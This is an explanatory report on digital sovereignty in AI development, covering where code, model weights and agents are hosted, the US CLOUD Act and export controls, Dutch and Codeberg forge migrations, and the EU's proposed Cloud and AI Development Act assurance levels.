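# Digital sovereignty in AI development: where code, model weights and agents are hosted, and what this means for safety oversight

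## What AI code, weights and agents depend on, and which states can reach them

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state or region to decide how the digital systems it depends on run, and under whose law. In AI development, those systems include the websites where programmers keep their code, the files that hold a trained model, the software that lets a model act on a computer, and the data centres and chips that all of these run on. American companies operate most of these systems, and Chinese companies operate much of the rest. Governments elsewhere worry that a foreign state could read what passes through these services or order the operators to stop serving a country.

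The European Commission's Joint Research Centre defines the EU's digital sovereignty as a capacity for "strategic independence in the digital domain" that leaves the Union "open and connected to global networks". The definition appears in *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. Independence and openness are in tension, and the definition does not specify how much of one a government should give up for the other.

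Pohle and Thiel (2020), in *Digital sovereignty*, call digital sovereignty "highly contested" and conclude that it now works more as a "discursive practice" in politics than as a legal concept. They sort the claims made for it by whose self-determination is at stake. Deutsche Telekom's failed proposal to keep European internet traffic off routes outside Europe concerned the autonomy of states. Gaia-X, a Franco-German plan to link small European cloud providers through a common standard, concerned the autonomy of the economy, and German funding for digital literacy concerned that of individual users. These aims can conflict, since a rule that keeps citizens' data at home also makes the data easier for the home state's own police and intelligence services to reach. *The European Strive for Digital Sovereignty* attributes part of the term's appeal to its vagueness, since politicians of any party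 can read their own priorities into it.

### The layers, from code to chips

Most software begins on a forge, a website or server where developers store code, review changes, track bugs and run automated tests. The largest is GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft. GitLab, its main commercial rival, is also an American company. A non-profit association in Berlin runs Codeberg under German law, and Gitee serves mainly Chinese developers under Chinese law. GitHub warns users in its documentation that its website and anything they upload to it may fall under the US Export Administration Regulations, the rules on which goods, software and technology may leave the country and who may receive them.

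Nearly all programs include code written by others. Developers' tools download ready-made components automatically, often by the hundred, from package registries. GitHub owns npm, the registry for JavaScript. The Python Software Foundation, an American non-profit, runs PyPI, the usual source of the Python libraries that most AI developers use. A team that moves its own code to Berlin may therefore still download most of its components from operators under US law.

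Model hubs similarly host and distribute model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The weights and the code to run them are enough to operate a model. Hugging Face, a New York company with French founders, runs the main international hub, and Alibaba runs ModelScope in China. A hub and a developer can be governed by different countries' laws, as when Alibaba, a Chinese company, distributes its Qwen models through Hugging Face, an American one. These models are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download and run their weights. A hub can stop distributing an open-weight model, but this does not affect copies already on users' machines.

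The developers of closed models keep the weights and sell access through a remote service. The customer sends a request over the network, and the developer or a partner runs the model on its own machines (a step called inference) and returns the answer. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok all work this way, and all four companies are American. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls the United States and China "producer states" and describes every other country as dependent to varying degrees. Losing access does harm faster at this layer than at any other, because the customer is left with nothing that still works. This happened to foreign users of two Claude models in June 2026, when a US export order took the models offline.

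A model does its work through agent infrastructure, which consists of a control program, connections to tools, isolated workspaces and the credentials that let the model log in to other systems. GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are the best-known American products for programming, and users can also run open-source control programs themselves. The legal position is hard to state in general because one agent's components may be in several countries. Under export rules, GitHub may supply Copilot to most destinations without a licence, but it needs authorisation for Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Belarus and the occupied Ukrainian regions of Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk.

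Much AI work runs in the cloud, on computers that customers rent over the network. Small language models can run on an ordinary computer, but training a large one takes high-performance machines, which a company must either rent or buy and maintain itself. American companies hold most of the European cloud market. According to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the proposed regulation known as CADA, EU providers' share of that market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stagnated since, while three companies from outside the EU control over 70%. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanies the proposal, gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google as examples of such very large providers. It attributes the fall to US providers taking most of the new business between 2017 and 2021, when demand was growing quickly, which raised their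 share from around half of the market to two-thirds. Because the market was growing, the fall in European providers' share does not mean that their sales shrank. The figures also cover cloud services in general, so they do not measure who runs Europe's AI. The Commission wants European providers to reach 30% by 2035, roughly their 2017 share, as Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* reported.

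The last dependency is on advanced AI chips. Singh and Sengupta (2025) note in *Sovereign AI* that US firms design most of these chips and that factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. US export rules can apply to the chips abroad because their design and manufacture use American technology. Chipmaking also depends on Europe, since the most advanced factories need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. But making these machines does not give Europe computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski put two countries' share of the world's computing power for frontier AI at about 90%.

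### Four meanings of "hosted in Europe"

A cloud provider can truthfully advertise a service as "hosted in Europe" without telling buyers who controls it. The phrase has at least four meanings, and a service may meet one but not the others.

Digital sovereignty can refer to where the machines are located. Governments use the phrase in this sense when they write localization rules, which require data, equipment or staff to stay in a given territory. Singh and Sengupta distinguish localization from sovereignty over data because a foreign company can still manage and open data stored on a local disk. Location still matters, though. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury demanded records from SWIFT, the Belgian-based network through which banks exchange payment messages. SWIFT had refused similar requests in the 1990s, but *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019)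 recounts that it found this one especially hard to resist because it kept a mirror copy of its records in Virginia.

Who owns an operator is separate from where its servers and staff are. An American parent company can direct a German subsidiary whose servers and staff are all in Frankfurt, and an investor can buy a European provider outright without moving any servers.

Ownership also does not determine whose law can compel the operator. An American court may claim jurisdiction over a company owned entirely by Europeans if the company has an office, a subsidiary or enough business in the United States. The company remains subject to the law of its home state, so the two governments may give it contradictory orders about the same file.

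The last test is who maintains the software. GitHub sells a version of its forge, GitHub Enterprise Server, that customers install in their own data centres. The customer controls the machines and the data, but the software and its updates still come from GitHub, and US rules bar the software's sale or re-export to Russia, Belarus, Iran and several other destinations. A French ministry running it on French machines would meet the other three tests but still rely on an American supplier for security fixes.

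CADA would also treat these matters separately. It proposes four grades for public-sector cloud services. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, the lowest grade requires infrastructure and customer data to be in the EU, the third adds European ownership and control (with an exception for approved countries), and the highest adds control over the software.

### The CLOUD Act

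The third meaning, legal compulsion, is prominent in Europe largely because of one American statute, the CLOUD Act. Congress passed it in March 2018, after a federal appeals court had ruled that Microsoft did not have to give investigators of a drug crime data stored on a server in Ireland. Its central provision, now section 2713 of the United States Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, requires providers of communication and remote computing services to preserve or disclose customer data within their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is stored inside or outside the United States. A US cloud company therefore cannot refuse an order merely because the data is in Dublin. The same rule seems to cover private code or model weights that a customer stores with such a company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the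 World* (2019) stresses that the law has limits. A judge must find probable cause of a specific crime before issuing a warrant for the content of communications, and the United States must already have jurisdiction over the company. The Act also lets Washington sign agreements under which each country's investigators can send orders directly to the other's providers. The Department is defending its own powers, but it fairly points out that France, Ireland, Spain and Denmark are among the states that also claim authority over data stored abroad. The United States differs from them less in legal principle than in how many foreigners keep their data with its companies. On 23 November 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio ordered US diplomats to counter foreign objections to the law, according to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns as Rubio directs diplomats to defend*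 (2026).

### Watching and cutting off

The central provision of the CLOUD Act covers disclosure, and a government needs other laws to shut off a service. The political scientists Farrell and Newman offer an explanation for why some states hold both powers and most hold neither. They argue that networks tend to concentrate because each new user gains most by joining the service that already has the most users, and that the companies running the resulting hubs are mainly in rich countries, above all the United States. Firms build these hubs for profit, but a state with jurisdiction over a hub can use it for political ends if its laws and institutions let it command the operator.

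One such use is to watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe every inmate. Their software example is PRISM, an intelligence programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, under which the US government compelled American technology companies to produce records about non-Americans. PRISM relied on surveillance law rather than the criminal-warrant rules that the CLOUD Act amended, so the safeguards that the Justice Department describes do not address the concern PRISM raised.

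The other use is to deny access, which is called the chokepoint effect. In July 2019, GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, confirmed that the company had blocked users in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US trade sanctions (Silicon Republic, *GitHub has blocked developers from Iran, Syria and Crimea*, 2019). GitHub lobbied for exemptions and later obtained a Treasury licence that restored its services in Iran. It still offers nothing to developers in North Korea, and in Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk it withholds private repositories, the code stores that only invited users can open. GitHub interprets the law as forbidding it even to let some blocked users download the contents of their own private repositories. It restricts users based on evidence of their location, such as internet addresses and payment history, rather than their nationality.

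In an article published that same summer, Farrell and Newman argued that the United States could watch internet traffic but could not use the internet as a chokepoint, because it lacked the domestic institutions to do so and had committed itself to an open network. They noted that sanctions applied to technology companies, with exceptions meant to keep communication open. Those exceptions proved narrow for forges, and the order of June 2026 has since shown that export law can provide the legal means to restrict access to frontier models. Their broader condition, that a state needs both the hub and the legal means to use it, has held up better. It also fits what happened in Europe in 2012, when an EU regulation passed under American pressure forced SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

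### Four positions

Governments and their advisers have drawn four main conclusions from this. Supporters of hosting at home want code, weights and agents kept on domestic or European services, and public buyers to choose suppliers under sovereignty rules. Supporters of export controls want producer states to use licences to decide who abroad may obtain the most capable models or the computing power to run them. Those who rely on open weights would download models that no foreign government can withdraw and run them on machines they control. Advocates of negotiated access doubt that most states can build frontier models, and would bargain for guaranteed supply while pooling computing capacity with their neighbours.

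A government can combine several of these positions, as Woodward and Rogoyski recommend for small and middle powers. They differ on three questions: whether changing hosts removes foreign control or leaves it in place at another layer; whether fragmentation, the splitting of shared code, model and cloud services between jurisdictions, helps or hinders the people who test, monitor and recall AI models; and whether it makes the supply chains for code and models safer.

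## The case for moving code to European platforms

The forge, the platform that hosts code, is the easiest layer of AI development for a European government to replace. Free software for running one is available, and an ordinary server can hold thousands of projects. Supporters of moving argue that because taxpayers pay for government code, it should sit on a platform that a public body controls, built on software that no vendor can make proprietary. The open-source office of the Dutch Interior Ministry sums this up as "Public money, public code", quoted in TechRadar's *That is why it is important to have full control*. The office reasons that state spending on improving free software also benefits the citizens and businesses who paid for it.

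People leave GitHub for different reasons, and a move that satisfies one may do nothing for another. Some object to American control. Eventuallycoding's *Migration de Github vers une alternative européenne* (2026) describes GitHub as one of the basic components of software-making that the United States monopolises. For code that is already public, a disclosure order under the CLOUD Act is hardly a threat, since anyone can read the code. The more serious risk is losing the service, as developers in Crimea did in 2019. Groenen's *code.overheid.nl*, a set of slides on the Dutch government's new forge, warns that the places where officials now do their open-source work could disappear.

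Dependence on a single vendor would be a problem even if Microsoft were a Dutch company. A vendor can raise prices or drop a feature, and customers who use its proprietary software for bug reports, tests and releases have to rebuild much of that setup before they can leave. The remedy is to use software that others can also run, regardless of the country they are in.

Other developers are reacting to GitHub's promotion of its Copilot AI assistant throughout the site, or to the use of public code to train models. Any host without these practices would suit them, including an American one.

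### The Dutch government's platform

Dutch government code was spread across GitHub and GitLab when the Interior Ministry began setting up its own forge. In November 2025 Jan Vlug, a software engineer who writes for the government's developer portal, published a recommendation on which software to use. According to Rudra (2026), in *Go Away Microsoft! The Netherlands is Quietly Building Its Own GitHub Replacement*, GitHub was ruled out first because it is proprietary, and Dutch policy prefers open source when the options are equally suitable. GitLab was ruled out later because it is open core, meaning that its Community Edition is free software but the company reserves some features for a proprietary Enterprise Edition. Both objections concern licensing rather than American law, and the first would also rule out a proprietary forge from a French company.

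The government also wanted to control the server. It told developers that people may directly run the programs they download from its repositories, so it has to be sure that nobody has tampered with them. TechRadar quotes its conclusion that "it is important to have full control over a Git forge". Running the server lets the ministry decide who may change a file and keep its own record of who did, but it also makes the government responsible for keeping intruders out. Confirming that a finished program matches its published source code still takes further checks, such as digital signatures and repeatable builds.

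Vlug recommended Forgejo, the software that runs the Codeberg forge. Forgejo began in 2022 as a fork, or independent continuation, of a similar program called Gitea, after Gitea's leaders transferred its name and web domains to a company. Botmonster Tech's *Gitea vs Forgejo, which self-hosted Git server to pick* (2026) explains that a company controls Gitea, while a German non-profit controls Forgejo. That non-profit is Codeberg e.V., which also runs Codeberg. Forgejo has no paid edition. Its licence, the GNU General Public License, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release the source code on the same terms. A company may still sell Forgejo hosting, but it cannot withdraw versions already published. The fork from Gitea showed that developers will continue a project independently when they distrust its owner.

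The forge, code.overheid.nl, opened as a pilot on 24 April 2026. The ministry's open-source office started it with the government's developer portal, the Opensourcewerken network, and DAWO, a project to build a digital workplace less dependent on outside suppliers. SSC-ICT, a Dutch government IT provider, manages the servers. Digital Government's announcement, *Soft launch of open-source code platform for government* (2026), calls Forgejo a "European, and sovereign alternative to GitHub and GitLab" but adds that not every public body can use the platform yet. Those that can pay nothing to publish code, track bugs and review each other's changes, and the organisers ask them to help improve the platform.

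Within two weeks, Rudra found four ministries on the platform (Finance, Foreign Affairs, Agriculture and Interior) and municipalities including The Hague and Utrecht. The Electoral Council had uploaded Abacus, its program for counting votes and allocating seats. The Interior Ministry had posted source code from the national login system, DigiD, after releasing that code under a freedom-of-information ruling. Groenen's undated slides show growth from 10 to 50 organisations since April. They also list archiving and backing up code and bug reports among the platform's purposes.

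A count of organisations does not measure how much work has moved. A public register kept by developer.overheid.nl, the government's developer portal, lists 3,211 open-source repositories, and an organisation can join code.overheid.nl while keeping most of its projects elsewhere. The portal itself, for example, still linked to its GitHub account in the page header of *Hoe we WCAG beter willen maken* (de Vries, 2026), a post about web accessibility that it published on 19 November 2026.

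The political commitment is also fairly weak. On 1 October 2026 the national government, provinces, municipalities and Surf, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and colleges, signed an agreement to work with open source routinely. Each signatory has to make someone responsible for promoting it, but the agreement obliges them only to make an effort (Monterie, 2026, *Overheden beloven meer opensource te gebruiken*). Gina Plat, an adviser in the Interior Ministry's open-source office, had earlier said the biggest challenge was administrative resolve, because willing organisations often get stuck in bureaucracy and endless meetings. The responsible state secretary, Willemijn Aerdts, conceded that open source is not always the easiest or cheapest option but defended it as a route to independence.

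### Other public forges, and the projects that left GitHub

The European Commission and Germany opened public forges earlier and gave more weight to sharing code between administrations. The Commission launched code.europa.eu in 2022, after easing its internal rules on releasing software as open source, and EU institutions publish their projects there. Germany launched openCode the same year. ZenDiS, a state-owned company set up to reduce the administration's dependence on individual suppliers, now runs it so that federal, state and local authorities can find and reuse each other's programs. Both platforms run on servers under European control and use GitLab, which the Dutch government later turned down. Self-hosting GitLab removes the American host but leaves an American company in charge of the main version of the software. That dependence is limited because others could continue the free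 edition themselves, as they did with Gitea, although they would have to do without the paid features.

Independent projects mostly go to Codeberg, and the best-known of them left GitHub because of complaints about its service rather than American law. Andrew Kelley, who leads the Zig programming language, announced its move in November 2025. He complained that GitHub had left faults in its automated testing service unfixed and was pressing Copilot on people who report bugs, although Zig forbids contributions made with language models. Gentoo, a volunteer-built version of Linux, began moving in February 2026. *D should follow* (Gandham, 2026), addressed to developers of the D programming language, cites a headline that gives Gentoo's motive as "Avoiding Copilot". Gentoo had less to move than Zig because it already kept its main repositories on its own servers and used GitHub for copies and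 outside contributions.

*Kijk eens naar deze Franse middelbare scholen* (Hoeffnagel, 2026), a column on digital sovereignty, mentions the move of NLnet Labs, a Dutch maker of software for the internet's address system. GNU Guix, a tool for installing software, moved to Codeberg from servers of the free-software movement rather than from GitHub. Its developers wanted to replace an email-based process that put off newcomers. They took up the proposal in February 2025 and decided on it by consensus. *One Year with Codeberg* explains that their rules required participants to state their needs and suggest changes rather than merely oppose the plan.

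### What moves easily and what does not

A project's code and its history are the easiest part to move. Nearly all forges are built around Git, a program that records every version of a set of files. A developer copies the full repository, including its history, and uploads it to an empty one on the new forge, which takes minutes for most projects. Git computes each version's identifier from its contents and the history before it, so the developer can check that nothing changed during the move.

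Bug reports, known as issues, and discussions of proposed changes are stored in the forge's own database, outside Git. Forgejo has a tool that imports them from GitHub, but the people who wrote the old comments usually have no account on the new server, so their names appear only as text. Links can also break. Forgejo used to read some links in a project's documents as starting from the top of the website rather than the top of the project. Forgejo (2026) changed this in version 17.0, released on 15 October, partly to make migration easier. Zig avoided a full import by leaving its old issues on GitHub and starting afresh on Codeberg.

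Automated tests take more work to move. On GitHub, a file in the repository lists the steps, and GitHub's machines run them after every change. Forgejo reads a similar format, but some steps rely on GitHub's own services and need rewriting. The project must also find machines to run the tests on, which is hardest for software that has to work on Windows and macOS. It must re-enter passwords and keys too, because GitHub does not export them.

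Moving a project also complicates distribution. Users' tools may be set to download finished packages from a GitHub address, so the project has to publish them somewhere else and tell users. If it releases through npm or PyPI, it also has to authorise the new forge's release process there, and it still depends on an American registry. The project also loses GitHub's Dependabot, which warns it when one of its components has a known flaw and proposes an update. Open-source tools such as Renovate can do part of this, but someone has to run them.

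A project cannot move its contributors by itself. They have to open new accounts and learn where the project has gone, and those who only want to fix a single bug may not bother. Donors can also be tied to GitHub through its Sponsors payment service, and Zig asked its supporters to switch to another service.

Free software makes it possible to leave a forge, but maintenance continues after the move. Gitea users could once switch to Forgejo with a simple upgrade, but according to Botmonster Tech, Forgejo 10.0 was the last version that could read a Gitea database directly, and only from Gitea 1.22 or earlier. Administrators installing Forgejo's October release were also asked to check certain automatic notifications to other systems and convert them by hand. On GitHub, Microsoft's staff do most of this maintenance.

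### Codeberg's size and its vote on AI

Codeberg is much smaller than GitHub, with a few hundred thousand accounts in autumn 2025, when GitHub reported more than 180 million developers. Codeberg runs on donations and owns its hardware, while GitHub has access to Microsoft's money and data centres. *Codeberg* (Laoutaris, 2025), a comparison of the two forges updated in June 2026, lists new storage quotas and the Codeberg association's first public budget among the recent changes. GitHub offers free private repositories and gives public projects free automated testing on its standard machines. Codeberg discourages private repositories and expects projects to limit their use of tests and storage. Neither is suitable for large model weights, because GitHub blocks single files above 100 megabytes and Codeberg's quotas are tight. Projects that switch forges therefore move the code around a model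 but leave the model itself on its hub.

In July 2026 Codeberg's members voted on two motions about AI. One commits the association never to use its users' code or data to train generative models. The other bans most AI-generated projects, and passed on 22 July by 358 votes to 144, with 14 abstentions. Codeberg's *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* puts turnout at around half of the active members, which implies that roughly a thousand people could vote on the rules for all the site's users.

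According to It's FOSS's *Codeberg Has Drawn a Hard Line on Use of AI*, the new rule is clause 2.7 of the Terms of Use. It prohibits projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools, as quoted in OMG! Ubuntu's *Codeberg bans AI generated code* (2026). Codeberg's informal guidance is milder. It is unlikely to act against projects with an active community or a substantial history from before language models, or against maintainers who accepted some AI-written contributions from others. It will probably tolerate small experiments and personal scripts. Projects that may no longer be welcome include those written and maintained with heavy use of language models, those that agents create autonomously, and AI-written tools that make language models easier to use. Codeberg promises no mass deletion and does not plan to spend much on scanning for violations.

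Codeberg gives cost as one reason for its ban on AI-generated projects. It describes projects with one developer and almost no users that consume as much testing capacity and storage as some of its largest communities. It also blames AI for the price of hardware. A type of drive that it bought for €700 some years ago now costs €3,700 and is often out of stock. Companies gathering training data add to the load by using automated programs to read every page of the site, when they could download each repository once. Codeberg gives no figure for the share of its capacity that AI-generated projects use, so it is hard to tell how much the ban will save.

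The remaining reasons concern collaboration. Codeberg argues that free software depends on developers sharing and maintaining code together, while users of language models tend to generate single-use programs that nobody maintains. Maintainers lose time reviewing careless AI-written contributions and have begun to distrust contributions made in good faith. The association also fears "license laundering", in which a model reproduces code from its training data without the license terms that require sharing.

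In *Codeberg Divides*, Armin Ronacher (2026), a well-known Python developer who wants GitHub to have competition, accepts Codeberg's right to decide this but thinks it decided badly. Ronacher cannot say what percentage of several recent projects a machine wrote, so the rule is vague and probably hard to enforce. Ronacher expects moderate users to leave and argues that a stricter ban might even have been better. Ronacher needs a host to be predictable and reasonably neutral, but not necessarily democratic, and believes that a democratic host "without a clear constitution" can be less predictable and less neutral than a corporation. Codeberg's guidance partly addresses this concern by sparing most established projects, but it is informal and easy to change, so a developer of AI tools cannot safely plan around it.

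SourceHut, a smaller forge like Codeberg, had been considering limits on generative AI for some time and decided in August to change its own terms after consulting its users (SourceHut 2026). Free-software developers do not all agree. Debian, one of the oldest Linux projects, held a ranked vote the same month in which allowing AI-assisted contributions under conditions beat a ban by 273 to 111 in the direct comparison (Debian 2026). That vote was about contributions to Debian's own system, and unlike the forges, Debian does not pay to store other people's code.

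The vote means that the leading independent forge in Europe is closed to much of the AI development that sovereignty policy is supposed to bring to Europe. Codeberg would now turn away a European team that builds agent software largely with agents, leaving it to use a commercial host or run its own server. Running its own server is realistic because the ban applies to Codeberg's website and not to the Forgejo software, which anyone may install and run under different rules. The Dutch government does this on code.overheid.nl, where it sets its own terms. Its new Digital Service has chosen AI-assisted programming as one of four priority projects, as developer.overheid.nl (2026) reported in September. However, the government still relies on the Forgejo community to improve the software, and that community's parent association considers generative AI incompatible with responsible free software.

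### Objections and replies

Critics' first objection to moving is that projects would lose contributors. TechRadar doubts that a government forge can attract as many as GitHub and expects a community to take years to build. Losing contributors matters less for a vote-counting program, whose main developers are on the public payroll, than for a small library that depends on bug fixes from strangers. Supporters reply that a project can keep a mirror, an automatically updated copy, on GitHub so that people still find it there, though someone then has to redirect the people who report bugs on the copy. Forgejo's developers are also working on federation, which would let a user of one server take part in projects on another without a new account, much as email works between providers. Federation could connect the European forges to one another, but it can't reach GitHub's users unless GitHub takes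 part.

Funding is the harder problem. Codeberg relies on donations to buy drives that now cost several times their old price, and TechRadar questions how the Dutch platform will pay for its upkeep if it counts on developers volunteering their help. The Dutch answer is public money. Groenen wants the state to help build the platform instead of thinking like a buyer, and to contribute its improvements to Forgejo wherever possible so that every other user benefits. If several governments did this, they would share the cost, but the October agreement does not guarantee that because it binds the signatories to make an effort, not to provide a budget.

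Reliability depends on funding. Codeberg admits that automated data collection slows its service and that its defences against scraping sometimes limit or block legitimate users. GitHub also has outages, but it has far more staff to deal with them. A mirror also helps with outages, because a team can keep working from a second copy of the code while the main forge is down. But a mirror does not restore the tests or the release process, so a government that has to issue an urgent security fix during an outage needs a second place to build and publish it.

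## The case for sovereignty rules in cloud purchasing

When a ministry moves its code from GitHub to its own forge, GitHub loses a customer that often paid little or nothing, so such moves barely affect American companies' hold on the European cloud market. Supporters of sovereignty rules therefore want to change what governments buy. European providers need steady customers before they can finance large data centres. If legislators required every ministry, court and public hospital to buy services that met common conditions, providers would have a reason to offer them.

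The European Commission expects private buyers to follow the public sector, because companies in regulated industries tend to copy its requirements. It also thinks weaker rules have failed. Data protection law led authorities and providers to tighten their contracts for sending data abroad, but the Commission judges that this brought "compliance solutions rather than concrete changes". It is equally sceptical of the "sovereign" versions that big cloud companies now sell in Europe, arguing that foreign laws still apply to these services and that a foreign government could still disrupt them.

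CADA, the regulation the European Commission proposed in June 2026, would write the purchasing rules into EU law. It would also speed up data centre construction and support AI research, alongside the EU's planned AI gigafactories.

### The four assurance levels

CADA grades cloud services by four Union assurance levels. A provider must meet all the conditions of the lower levels before it can reach a higher one. The conditions, from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), are roughly these:

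| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | EU company; equipment and customer data in the EU unless the buyer requires otherwise | Staff, subcontractors and technical support also in the EU | As level 2 | As level 2, with no exception for sensitive data |
| Can a foreign company or state control the provider? | Yes | Yes, with safeguards | Only from approved countries, with safeguards | No |
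| Staff | No nationality rule | EU citizens if the buyer needs them | EU citizens | EU citizens |
| Software | Current security standards | List of components, source-code audits of foreign security software, exit plan | As level 2 | No foreign control over development or maintenance |
| Foreign orders | No proof of resistance | Proof that a foreign state cannot obtain data, stop the service or impose its sanctions | Same proof from providers under approved foreign control | No foreign parent to pass on an order |
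| Assessment | Provider's own declaration | Independent audit | Independent audit | Independent audit |

Control means the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, directly or through other companies. Auditors would trace every owner with at least 5% of the capital or votes and examine loans and long-term supply contracts. A small American shareholding would not disqualify a provider. A European-owned company could still be disqualified if it depended so heavily on one foreign supplier that the supplier could dictate its strategy.

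From level 2 upwards, providers must also block any remote feature that would let a software supplier disable or tamper with the service. They need a tested plan for switching to other software if the supplier fails or a foreign government restricts it.

Level 4 is much stricter and bars any foreign organisation from controlling how the software develops. This could be a problem even for open-source software, because American foundations oversee many of the programs that clouds run on, including Kubernetes, which manages software across large numbers of servers. The licence allows a European company to maintain its own version, but under the annex, influence over maintenance priorities and security fixes counts as control. A provider might have to show that it could maintain Kubernetes without the foundation's help.

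### Who chooses the level and who checks it

Within a year of the law entering into force, and every two years after that, each national government would have to list the public activities that use cloud services and help to preserve "public order". These activities would come from defence, policing, justice and border control, and from sectors such as energy and health. The government would assign each activity level 2, 3 or 4, based on how sensitive the data is and what harm would follow if a foreign state read it or the service stopped. EU institutions would do the same for their own activities.

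The Commission would write the method and could overrule a government that chose an unsuitable level. If an activity needed a better service, the public body would have at most 12 months to move it. All other public bodies would have to use level 1 services.

Providers would apply for recognition to the authority in the country of their main establishment. For level 1, they would assess themselves and the authority would review the evidence, but small and medium-sized firms would get recognition automatically. For the higher levels, providers would choose and pay an independent auditor, and have the result reviewed every year. Authorities in other member states would have 60 days to object to a draft decision, and the Commission could settle disputes. Recognition would apply throughout the EU, so a Portuguese provider could sell to a Finnish ministry without repeating the procedure.

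A public body could set the levels aside in three situations: when no recognised service meets its need, when a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or when compliance would cost disproportionately more. *The Cloud and AI Development Act*, a note from the Belgian law firm Eubelius, observes that the proposal gives no threshold for disproportionate cost. The Commission's proposed Industrial Accelerator Act presumes that a cost difference above 25% is disproportionate. Eubelius expects competitors to challenge public bodies that use this exception.

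### Points for European suppliers, and open source

The levels determine which services may compete for a contract. A separate rule would give bidders credit for "Union added value" when a public body buys innovative cloud services or AI systems. Evaluators would consider whether the bidder strengthens European supply chains, builds on technology developed in the EU, innovates there and uses European hardware where possible. An American company could earn some of this credit, because the criteria concern what a bidder contributes rather than its nationality.

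The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120, or 12.5%, for added value. This figure appears only in the proposal's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding. The article sets no weight. The article does require that the criterion not be decisive, which is hard to reconcile with giving it any points. Suppose a foreign bidder earns 95 of the other 105 points and none for added value, while a European bidder earns 85 and the full 15. The European bidder wins 100 to 95 only because of added value. In most contests the effect would be smaller, since the bidders' added-value scores would usually differ by less than 15 points.

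CADA would also let the Commission buy cloud services, software and AI systems on behalf of national and local authorities, once at least two member states had signed an agreement with it. A small town could then use a contract the Commission had negotiated for many buyers. Governments would have to aim to award at least 25% of their cloud and AI purchasing to innovative small and medium-sized firms.

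The open-source provisions carry out part of the EU Open Source Strategy, through which the Commission wants to promote open European alternatives at every layer from infrastructure to applications. They are weaker than their heading, "open source first", implies. Governments would have to encourage public bodies to use open standards and open-source components, taking security, cost and other objective criteria into account. Dutch policy already prefers open source when two products are equally good, but the provisions would not require this. Public bodies would not have to publish their code, but those that chose to would have to use a repository connected to a common EU catalogue, and code.overheid.nl could apply to connect. A network of government open-source offices would exchange experience and guidance.

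### Which of these duties reach AI

CADA treats remote access to an AI system as a cloud service. If a ministry pays for a chatbot or a coding assistant that runs on someone else's computers, the service needs at least level 1. The same probably applies to a paid account on a hosted forge.

According to the recitals, that definition excludes the AI system and its underlying model. The assurance levels therefore apply to the company that runs the service, its staff and its data centres, but not to whoever trained the model. They also do not apply when a public body runs an open-weight model on its own machines. If the public body rents the machines, the rental counts as a cloud service, but the model still does not.

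The added-value criterion is broader, covering AI systems as well as cloud services. A public body buying innovative AI software to install on its own computers would have to score bids on their European contribution, including whether the bidder uses models developed in the EU. The provisions on joint purchasing and encouraging open source also apply to AI. But none of these provisions would stop a government from relying entirely on a foreign model.

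### A US-owned cloud for a health ministry

An imaginary health ministry wants an AI model to summarise doctors' letters. The German subsidiary of a US cloud company offers to run a closed American model in Frankfurt, on what it advertises as a "sovereign cloud".

The offer could pass level 1. The subsidiary is an EU company, and the letters, summaries and usage records stay in Frankfurt. Engineers in Seattle may help with faults if the subsidiary can trace and control what they do. The subsidiary must also guarantee that US law does not require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. The model must run in Europe too, because forwarding letters to a server in Virginia would break the rule on customer data. Handing letters to American prosecutors under the CLOUD Act would also break that rule, but at level 1 the subsidiary does not have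 to prove in advance that it could refuse.

At level 2, auditors would look for evidence that the subsidiary is unable "legally, technically and operationally" to comply with a foreign request for data, even encrypted data, or to disrupt the service. Encryption with keys that only the ministry holds protects stored letters well, but it helps less while the model is running, because the model needs readable text. Some processors can shield data from the cloud operator during computation, which narrows the technical gap. The legal requirement is harder to meet because the subsidiary still answers to its US parent. Judging whether any US-owned provider can resist a foreign order in practice requires evidence about companies and courts, which the drafting of CADA cannot supply.

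The ministry also has to consider that the US government could prohibit supplying the model to foreigners, which would stop the summaries even if nobody touched the data centre. Level 2 requires providers to prevent foreign governments from disrupting the service, which here is remote access to the AI system. The subsidiary might satisfy an auditor by keeping an open-weight model installed and tested as a replacement. The proposal does not say whether a weaker substitute would be enough, although for ordinary software it accepts "minimal viable functionality" when no equivalent exists.

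The list of audit evidence in the annexes also seems to require any provider under foreign control to show that the Commission has approved its owner's home country, but the conditions require such approval only at level 3. Taken literally, the list would exclude every US-owned provider from level 2. This is probably a drafting error, since the list is described as indicative and cites the wrong article.

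At level 3 the offer fails unless the Commission approves the United States. Before a country can be approved, the Commission must have decided that it protects personal data adequately, and the country must open its own cloud market and public contracts to EU providers. It must also have no measures that force cloud companies to cut off customers, enforce sanctions the EU does not accept, or withhold state-of-the-art technology. US sanctions law and the export order of June 2026 make it difficult to see how the United States could qualify now.

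The American company could instead license its software to a joint venture under European control. The annexes expressly allow joint ventures with foreign companies, as long as the licence and other commercial ties do not give the foreign company control. Such a venture could reach level 3 with American software, but the American company's control over updates would disqualify it from level 4.

A European provider with its own software could reach level 4, the highest level, and still run the same American model, because the assessment does not cover the model. The provider would need the developer's permission, and developers of closed models guard their weights closely. If it got permission, the ministry's letters would be protected from a foreign cloud owner, but the ministry would still depend on a foreign company for the model that processes them.

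### Criticisms and replies

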